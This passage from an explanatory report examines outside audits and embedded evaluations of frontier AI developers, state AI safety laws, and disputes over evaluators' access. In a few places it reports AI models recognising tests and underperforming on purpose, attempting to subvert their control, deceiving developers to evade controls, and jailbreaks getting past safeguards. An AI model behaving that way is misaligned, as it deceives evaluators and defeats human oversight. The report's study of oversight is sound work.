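The last reason is "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards. When Apollo tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it found strong evaluation awareness and evidence that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose.

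A test provides weaker evidence if the model can recognise it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and has a test that detects a deceptive model 80% of the time and never flags an honest one. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 2%. But if a deceptive model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well, the test detects it only 40% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. If a deceptive model always recognises the test and behaves well, a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

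Inside access helps because evaluators can study records of real work, where models had no test to recognise, but it is only a partial remedy. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of oversight, as well as of tests, affects how models behave.

### The first two visits

According to Charnock and colleagues, the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place in March 2026. One researcher from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks examining some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses. The exercise was small, but it is the best evidence so far that an outsider with inside access can find problems a company's own staff have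 missed.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than a small team could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

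Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site assessment is common in other industries, including nuclear power, banking and meat production. This supports their claim that such visits are practical, but inspectors in those industries often work for the state, and the company cannot simply refuse them entry. METR was invited, so its position was closer to that of the pymetrics auditors than to that of the Netherlands Court of Audit, which has a legal right to inspect records.

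### Assurance levels and abstraction errors

Visits this short support only limited conclusions. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026, partly to make such limits clear.

Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period with limited access, roughly like the outside testing that companies already allowed. The auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust, so they cannot be sure it hasn't left out something important. At higher levels, auditors have more time, see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At Level 4, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them, and governments could rely on the results to enforce an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for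 the most advanced ones.

An evaluator who spends six weeks in OpenAI's offices but sees only the tests and records that OpenAI has selected still has to trust the company about the rest, so working on site does not by itself raise the level of assurance.

Brundage and colleagues also warn about "abstraction errors", in which a true finding about one part of a company misleads readers about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a company's monitoring software flags 90% of the harmful actions in the activity it covers. If the software covers only half of what the company's AI agents do, and staff respond in time to 80% of the flags, the company stops 36% of harmful actions (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8). The 90% figure is correct, but a reader could easily mistake it for the company's overall success rate. A finding about a weak safeguard can also make a company look less safe than it is,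 since another safeguard may make up for the weak one.

For this reason, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators assess all three links: whether monitoring covers the activity that matters, whether it reliably flags harmful behaviour, and whether staff review the flags properly. They also recommend assessing the restrictions the company places on its agents and the models' tendencies towards deception and similar behaviour. METR's visit to Anthropic covered only part of one of these areas, so even a perfect result would have been little evidence of Anthropic's overall safety.

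### From a public pledge to four agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to control the pace of frontier development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host these evaluators because they were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. He committed the company to a continuing arrangement.

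OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September with a promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The Hugging Face incident had recently alarmed the field, and the promises were popular with safety researchers. But employees of the same company can have very different access, so how much evaluators would get depended largely on which employees Altman had in mind.

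On 22 September OpenAI published its own priorities for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix findings before publication. Pymetrics had a similar right in 2020. Delay is sensible for security weaknesses, because publishing them before they are fixed could help attackers, but the case for it is much weaker when the finding is that managers ignored a warning.

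Apollo Research was pleased with the companies' commitments but cautious about how they would carry them out. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

In September, the White House also reached a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In October, Karl Koch, who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that recent firings at OpenAI exposed the risks of this approach. His point also matters for embedded evaluation, because employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to be frank with an outside evaluator.

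On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of most of the projects:

- Apollo Research would assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It would set its own priorities within that run. The two had also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
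- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would examine the quality of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, would help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire differs from the other three because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. If so, Goodfire would be a supplier rather than a third-party auditor in the usual sense. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, although it is unusual for a client to want to buy its auditor.

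OpenAI described the agreements as part of keeping its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but noted that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The accord was easier to satisfy. The White House published its deadlines on 3 December, giving the companies until 31 December to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract,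 before the auditor had examined anything.

### Transluce's terms

Before starting work, Transluce published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They could also read the models' raw chains of thought (the step-by-step text a model produces before it answers), selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

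This is much more than an ordinary outside tester gets. With the transcripts and raw chains of thought, Transluce may be able to check whether one of OpenAI's tests missed deception visible in the model's reasoning. But Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

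Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. Forgoing a fee removes one reason to please the company, but it raises the worry that the pymetrics auditors had about working for free. An evaluator that charges nothing needs another funder, and six weeks of unpaid work is easier to sustain than the continuous assessment Charnock and colleagues recommend.

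OpenAI must approve each team member in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. This screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over who assesses it. Transluce does not list staff selection among the things it will report on.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

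Evaluators wanted inside access largely because dangerous behaviour may first appear in models that the public cannot use. Transluce can study at least one such model, but the second restriction limits its public findings to released ones. If OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on its newest internal model, readers of the public report would learn only about the good results. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding its unreleased models' abilities from competitors, but that is a weaker reason for withholding whether a safety test works.

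Transluce's terms guarantee the full, unredacted findings only to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to this committee, and can also approach the committee directly. This reporting arrangement resembles the tiers that Brundage and colleagues proposed, in which the board gets the complete report and the public gets less. It is weaker than the EU's system for online platforms because the committee belongs to the organisation being assessed, whereas in the EU regulators receive the complete audit and the reasons for each redaction.

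### Apollo's terms

Apollo's pilot was larger. Apollo Research planned to have six people work within OpenAI for four months on what it calls subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or control, or that of its successors. OpenAI's announcement divided the work into four claims:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
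4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Stating the claims in advance is a strength because each one could turn out to be false, whereas a vague verdict that a model is "safe" is hard to check. Each claim also needs different evidence. The first needs training data and records, and the third needs records of how OpenAI's staff use its models, which testing cannot replace.

Apollo agreed to publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. According to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which it calls "meta-transparency".

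Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test before using a new model. Apollo could look for the test's records and, if they didn't settle the question, ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

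This protects OpenAI against the publication of gossip and honest mistakes, and it gives the engineer some protection. But the company can also keep an accurate account out of the report by declining to confirm it. The reader would know that something was missing but not whether it was serious.

OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to. It approves a list of employees in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would presumably discourage an employee with a complaint about the company. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

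Charnock and colleagues' recommendations are a useful standard of comparison for both pilots:

| | Recommended | Transluce | Apollo Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | Like that of staff who do similar assessments; the company gives reasons for refusals | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, according to OpenAI's announcement |
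| Reports | Detailed, at least every quarter | One, with a fuller assessment intended in 2027 | Two |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; nothing on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

These are pilots, and Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as an interim step where continuous assessment is not yet feasible. One of their main recommendations, which both pilots meet, is that the evaluator should say whether redactions affect its conclusions.

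### The December dispute

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about what they had agreed to. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI now took the entire assessment to mean "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He added that the company was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued.

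Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, supported Apollo in a memo. The group argued that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced in November, that the announcement had already fallen short of Altman's pledge, and that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

Some of OpenAI's wording supports Chen. The company had promised only "selected" models and data, and had divided the assessment into stages, so access could start narrow and widen later in the pilot. But its list for the first stage included public and unreleased models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, which is much more than "one part of one model's training". In the quoted reply, Chen disputes Meinke's description but doesn't say what the initial access was.

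Nightingale's argument about the four claims is stronger still, because it doesn't depend on who promised what. Evidence from one part of one model's training could help determine whether that part encouraged subversion, but it couldn't show that OpenAI's models have never attempted subversion during internal use. Readers who took a favourable Apollo report on such evidence as a verdict on OpenAI's models in general would be making an abstraction error.

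EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, presumably because a limited pilot might lead to a better one. That is a reasonable decision, but it risks giving OpenAI credit for an audit that Apollo itself does not consider adequate.

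As of 5 December, the two sides were still negotiating. Faisal reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

### AEF-1 and minimum conditions

The dispute would have been easier to judge if there were an accepted standard for embedded evaluation, and OpenAI pointed to the lack of one when critics complained in November. The closest is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It does not certify that a model is safe. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, were early adopters. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI, so readers should be able to compare them with those of other evaluations.

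The Forum also organised an open letter on embedded evaluators specifically. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked for five things:

- Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.
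- Each company should host several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access, terms and findings, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them or having their funding withdrawn.
- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff.

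OpenAI's programme meets some of these conditions. It has four evaluators, and Transluce takes no fee, has editorial control and has a route to the board. The programme clearly fails the condition on access and, at least for Transluce, falls short on redaction. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The category applied to Transluce, "other non-public information", is far wider, since almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

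Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit if every frontier company had to host several. This is a reason for some caution about the demand for more evaluators. The conditions on editorial control and redaction are harder to dismiss as self-interest, because they would mostly make the evaluators' work easier for others to check.

### Capture and commercial redaction

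"Capture" is the tendency of an overseer to come to serve the organisation it oversees. Embedded evaluators are exposed to it because they work next to the people they assess and need permission to stay. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but the two organisations have not settled the details. A harsh first report could put that return at risk, and Transluce's staff could be aware of this without anyone at OpenAI making a threat.

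There is little sign of capture so far. Apollo complained publicly within weeks, and Transluce told readers at the start that it did not have employee-like access. Both had a lot to lose by speaking up. But it is a little worrying that Chen's reply to Apollo treated a public statement about the limits of access as improper pressure. Apollo regards the right to make such statements as essential to the pilot, and readers cannot judge its reports without such statements.

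OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict where people may work after an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues recommend such periods mainly to protect the developer's secrets, much as Christo Wilson agreed not to work for a competitor of pymetrics. Cooling-off periods would protect better against capture if they also kept evaluators from taking jobs at the company they had just assessed. Having several evaluators also reduces the risk of capture, as long as they can compare findings.

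Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, made a different objection, that the assessors see too little for their independence to matter much. She told NPR that their scope was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

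OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking safety claims. The reply is partly persuasive. Charnock and colleagues strongly favour embedded assessment, but they accept that evaluators on site are likely to come across more sensitive information than remote ones, sometimes by accident. Access to company-wide messages would make that problem worse, and an assessor checking one training run does not need to read about next year's products.

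However, this is mainly an argument for controlling what evaluators take away. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them physically away from unrelated work and limiting what they can remove from the site. A company that uses these precautions has less reason to restrict what evaluators see. Altman's phrase "employee-like access" also implies that OpenAI thought the risk was manageable in September.

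Redaction raises the same difficulty at the other end of the process. A company can have a good commercial reason to remove a passage that also embarrasses it, and an outsider cannot tell which reason led to the removal. Apollo's terms forbid redaction "simply" because a finding is unfavourable, but nearly any unfavourable finding from inside OpenAI will contain something confidential. In practice, the safeguard is the evaluator's right to report that a redaction mattered. If Transluce concluded that one of OpenAI's tests for deception was unreliable and OpenAI removed the evidence, Transluce could still tell readers that the restriction had affected its report. Readers would then know that they were taking Transluce's word for the rest.

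OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company invited outside experts partly to "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards". If readers' trust is well calibrated, the evaluators' warnings about their own access should lower it somewhat, whatever the final reports conclude, but nobody seems to have measured whether that has happened. Outside reports can at least change what people worry about. According to NPR, a report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development raised concern in November about how close companies are to AI that builds its own successors, and led to calls for regulation.

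Faisal writes that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and has offered outside assessors as the alternative. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in the riskiest tests. The December dispute supports their view in one respect, because Apollo had the expertise but could only negotiate or complain when it disagreed with OpenAI about access. Charnock and colleagues would eventually have evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to a government body. Under the terms that Transluce published, concerns can be escalated only as far as the board committee.

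## Whether AI developers act on published findings, and the first laws requiring yearly audits

A critical report from Apollo or Transluce will do little for safety if OpenAI doesn't act on it. The Expert Group's claim that audit reports make AI more trustworthy depends partly on developers fixing the problems outsiders find. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in *Under the radar?* (2024) that policy proposals at the time did not ensure that evaluation results led to meaningful action. Two years later, four researchers counted how often companies had publicly responded.

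### Counting the responses

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports on frontier AI. Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026. Stephen Casper, who also led the 2024 paper on black-box access, wrote the study with Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler.

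Most of these findings did not call for a response from a particular company, so the researchers kept only adverse results that rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard. They judged the hazard by the developers' own safety frameworks, which set out the dangers companies look for and what they will do about them. This left 211 findings, of which 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

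The count is harder to dismiss as alarmist because it uses the companies' own frameworks, which cover hazards that developers have said they take seriously. The researchers also set the criteria beforehand, so they could not adjust them after seeing which findings had gone unanswered.

For each finding, they looked for a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to have documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A general statement that the company had improved safety would not count. Some of this coding requires judgement, especially about proportionality. For example, if a company blocked the ten prompts in a report but left the underlying weakness alone, two careful readers might code the response differently.

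The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%). The Belfer Center study documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, there was a problem with the model's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had addressed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix. The testers reported that the final version blocked all the verified, high-severity "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could not properly run its own tests of the final version. Such a response could meet the study's definition if the company named the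 mitigation and the finding behind it, even though the government's testers could not check that the mitigation worked.

A university team might report, for example, that a model will help with a dangerous chemistry task if the request is in Welsh. If the company never mentioned the report but its next model refused the same request, the study would count the finding among the 154 unanswered ones, even though the company might have read the report and fixed the problem within a week.

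### What a missing response can mean

The 86% figure therefore measures missing public documentation, and companies may have ignored a much smaller share of the 179 findings. If they publicly documented every proper action with attribution, they acted properly on only about 14% of the findings. If they documented half of those actions this way, they acted on about 28%, and if they documented a fifth, on about 70%. The study can't distinguish these cases because nobody outside the companies knows what share of their actions they documented.

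There is some reason to think that *d* is low. Companies may not want to advertise a weakness, and they publish less about themselves than they used to. The third Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, found a decline since 2024 (Stanford, 2025). Still, a company that fixes a fault has an interest in taking credit for it, so it would be surprising if companies had acted on nearly all the findings they say nothing about.

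The definition also seems to exclude reasoned refusals. A company might show that the evaluator had made a mistake, or that another safeguard already dealt with the danger, which would be a good answer but not a mitigation. And companies had less time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 than to those from 2023.

Evaluators could narrow the possibilities by repeating their tests. If the model still helps with the chemistry task in Welsh, the company has not fixed the problem, whatever it did in private. If the model now refuses, the evaluators should try new requests in Welsh and other languages, because the company may have blocked only the examples in the report. Even a model that passes all these tests may have improved for unrelated reasons, such as better training data. To show that the report caused the change, someone would need the company's dated records, such as test results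 from before and after the fix and an engineer's request that cites the report.

Both kinds of evidence are hard to get. Brundage and colleagues note that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. The records are internal, so outsiders could check them only if the company published a response to each finding. The EU's yearly platform audits already require something similar, since a platform must say in writing which recommendations it rejects and why.

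The study also omits any findings that companies kept out of public reports, and it is unclear whether companies responded to those more or less often than to published ones. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. In October 2026, Stan reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because of worries about trade secrets.

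Such control is not universal. Charnock and colleagues point to METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. The report still left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

Companies' own publications do not make up for the missing findings either. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the reports that developers release with new models, and mapped 519 evaluations cited in them. It reports that 68% were internal and that developers had helped to fund some of the outside organisations.

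These gaps make 86% a poor estimate of how often companies fail to act. The study's more modest conclusion is well supported: there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently and in a way outsiders can verify. That is still a serious problem for anyone deciding how much to trust a developer, because a fix that isn't announced may make the model safer but gives the public no reason to believe it is.

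### Follow-up in other industries

The Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluation organisations with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that the AI field could adopt formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up from these sectors. In the chemistry example, the evaluators would have a right to test the model, and the company would have to respond to their report, fix the problem, let someone confirm the fix, and undergo a later check that the problem had not come back.

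A law can require a written reply to a recommendation without requiring anyone to follow it. When the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law gives the Secretary 90 days to reply in writing. The Secretary may refuse to carry out the recommendation but has to explain why. A similar rule for AI developers would leave them free to reject weak findings, and would largely remove the uncertainty about *d*.

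The comparison concerns how oversight is organised. It doesn't show that food or drug companies fix a larger share of the problems inspectors find, and a fair test of that would need the same count for another industry. The analogy is also imperfect because many established overseers are public bodies with legal powers, while AI evaluators include universities and nonprofits whose findings vary in quality. A company could reasonably object to a legal duty to respond to every academic paper about its models. Limiting the duty to serious findings from recognised evaluators would address much of that objection.

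### Disclosure laws in California and New York

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. The law relies mainly on disclosure. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties for certain frontier developers: publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the law extends whistleblower protections.

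*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law that followed use similar frameworks and, unlike the White House accord, are binding.

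New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its main duties resemble California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The state learns of incidents sooner under a shorter deadline, but a company may know very little after three days. Illinois also chose 72 hours and lets developers amend their reports later, which seems a sensible compromise.

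| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties in January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

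Incident reports would not show what happened to most of the findings in the Belfer Center study. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, such as a death after a company loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour. If an evaluator shows that a model *could* help someone build a weapon, the developer has no incident to report.

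The public will also see little of what companies do report. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom-of-information law. From 2029 a state agency will publish anonymised totals, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Advocates wanted California and New York to require outside audits, but both states dropped that provision from their final laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois became the first state to require them when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

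The audits apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires the developer to publish a framework covering ten topics and follow it. The topics include how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside evaluators, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes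 over $1 billion in property damage. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company whose chatbot discriminates or gives bad medical advice.

The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including complete versions of documents the company published with redactions. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. It chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These terms resemble the ones pymetrics agreed to, except that Illinois makes the audit mandatory.

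The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the requirements, recommend improvements to how the company ensures compliance, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the method and what kind of information the auditor reviewed. These details, which New York City's hiring audits often lack, would help readers judge how much the auditor could have known.

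Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency-management agency and its attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as it safely can. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets the same redaction rule for the documents that companies publish under SB 53.

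The officials who enforce the law may therefore see no more of the audit report than the public does. The Act lets them request the report, but the copy they receive is still subject to the permitted redactions. Another provision exempts any *unredacted* audit report they hold from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain one in some cases. On its face, though, the Act gives the attorney general less ability to check redactions than the EU's platform regulators have.

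The Act does not directly require a company to carry out the auditor's recommendations or answer them, but failing to follow the published framework is a violation. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Those sums are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the audit covers, so a large developer may worry more about publicity than the fine.

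SB 315 could still make some responses to published findings easier to verify. If a developer promises in its framework to investigate serious outside findings within 30 days, the auditor can check whether it did. But if the developer makes no promise about outside findings and only vaguely describes how it uses evaluators, the auditor will have little to check. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have fixed a dangerous weakness could therefore face a penalty.

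### Does the audit reward weak frameworks?

The last example points to the main objection to SB 315. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that scores above a set level on a test of bioweapon skills, and another promises only to "take test results into account". If the first company releases a model slightly above its limit, its auditor must report a material deviation, and the company may pay a fine. The second company could release a much more dangerous model after discussing the results at a meeting, and its auditor would find that it complied. Readers who compared only the auditors' conclusions would trust the wrong company, and the first company would have a good reason to weaken its promise the next year.

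The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, found that companies had published fuller safety frameworks but that these "have weak teeth". The frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority. In July 2026 Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The yearly audits required by law had not begun, so they cannot have caused this retreat, but it shows that companies are willing to lower their own standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

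One reply is that an audit can cover more than the company's promises. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a developer's claims and also judge its systems and practices against relevant outside standards. Under that approach, the second company would still get a clean result on compliance but do badly against the outside standards, and readers would see both results.

Illinois adopts only part of this approach. A company's framework must cover all ten topics, including how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. But the Act requires the company only to describe its approach and sets no minimum level of safety. The auditor recommends ways to ensure compliance, and the Act doesn't require it to say whether the company's thresholds are too lax. EY's audit of Facebook was similarly limited because it used Facebook's own definitions.

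A better defence of the Illinois law is that it makes companies' weak promises public. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so journalists and researchers can compare it with the old one and with competitors' frameworks. The audit adds evidence that they can't provide about whether the company keeps its promises when nobody outside is watching. Readers need this evidence as well as the framework itself, because even a strict framework does little good if staff ignore it. The Illinois audit mostly addresses how well a company follows its framework, rather than how strong the framework is.

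That defence depends on people making the comparison, and it doesn't remove the incentive to promise less. Outside standards would address this more directly, but they are at an early stage. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework as the only one generally recognised, and it is voluntary. California has enacted measures to develop standards for AI auditors and to bar unregistered auditors from working, while Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California measures. Competent, registered auditors would make the results more reliable, but they could still be auditing a weak promise unless the standards also specify what a safe company must do.

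Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws have in effect created a national compliance standard, because the largest developers operate nationwide. The Illinois law alone could produce public audit reports on most of the leading American companies. However, it sets no deadline for finishing the first reports. A company must hire an auditor every year from 2028, but the 30 days it has to publish the report start only when it receives it.

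## ZkAudit: proving facts about a model and its data without revealing them

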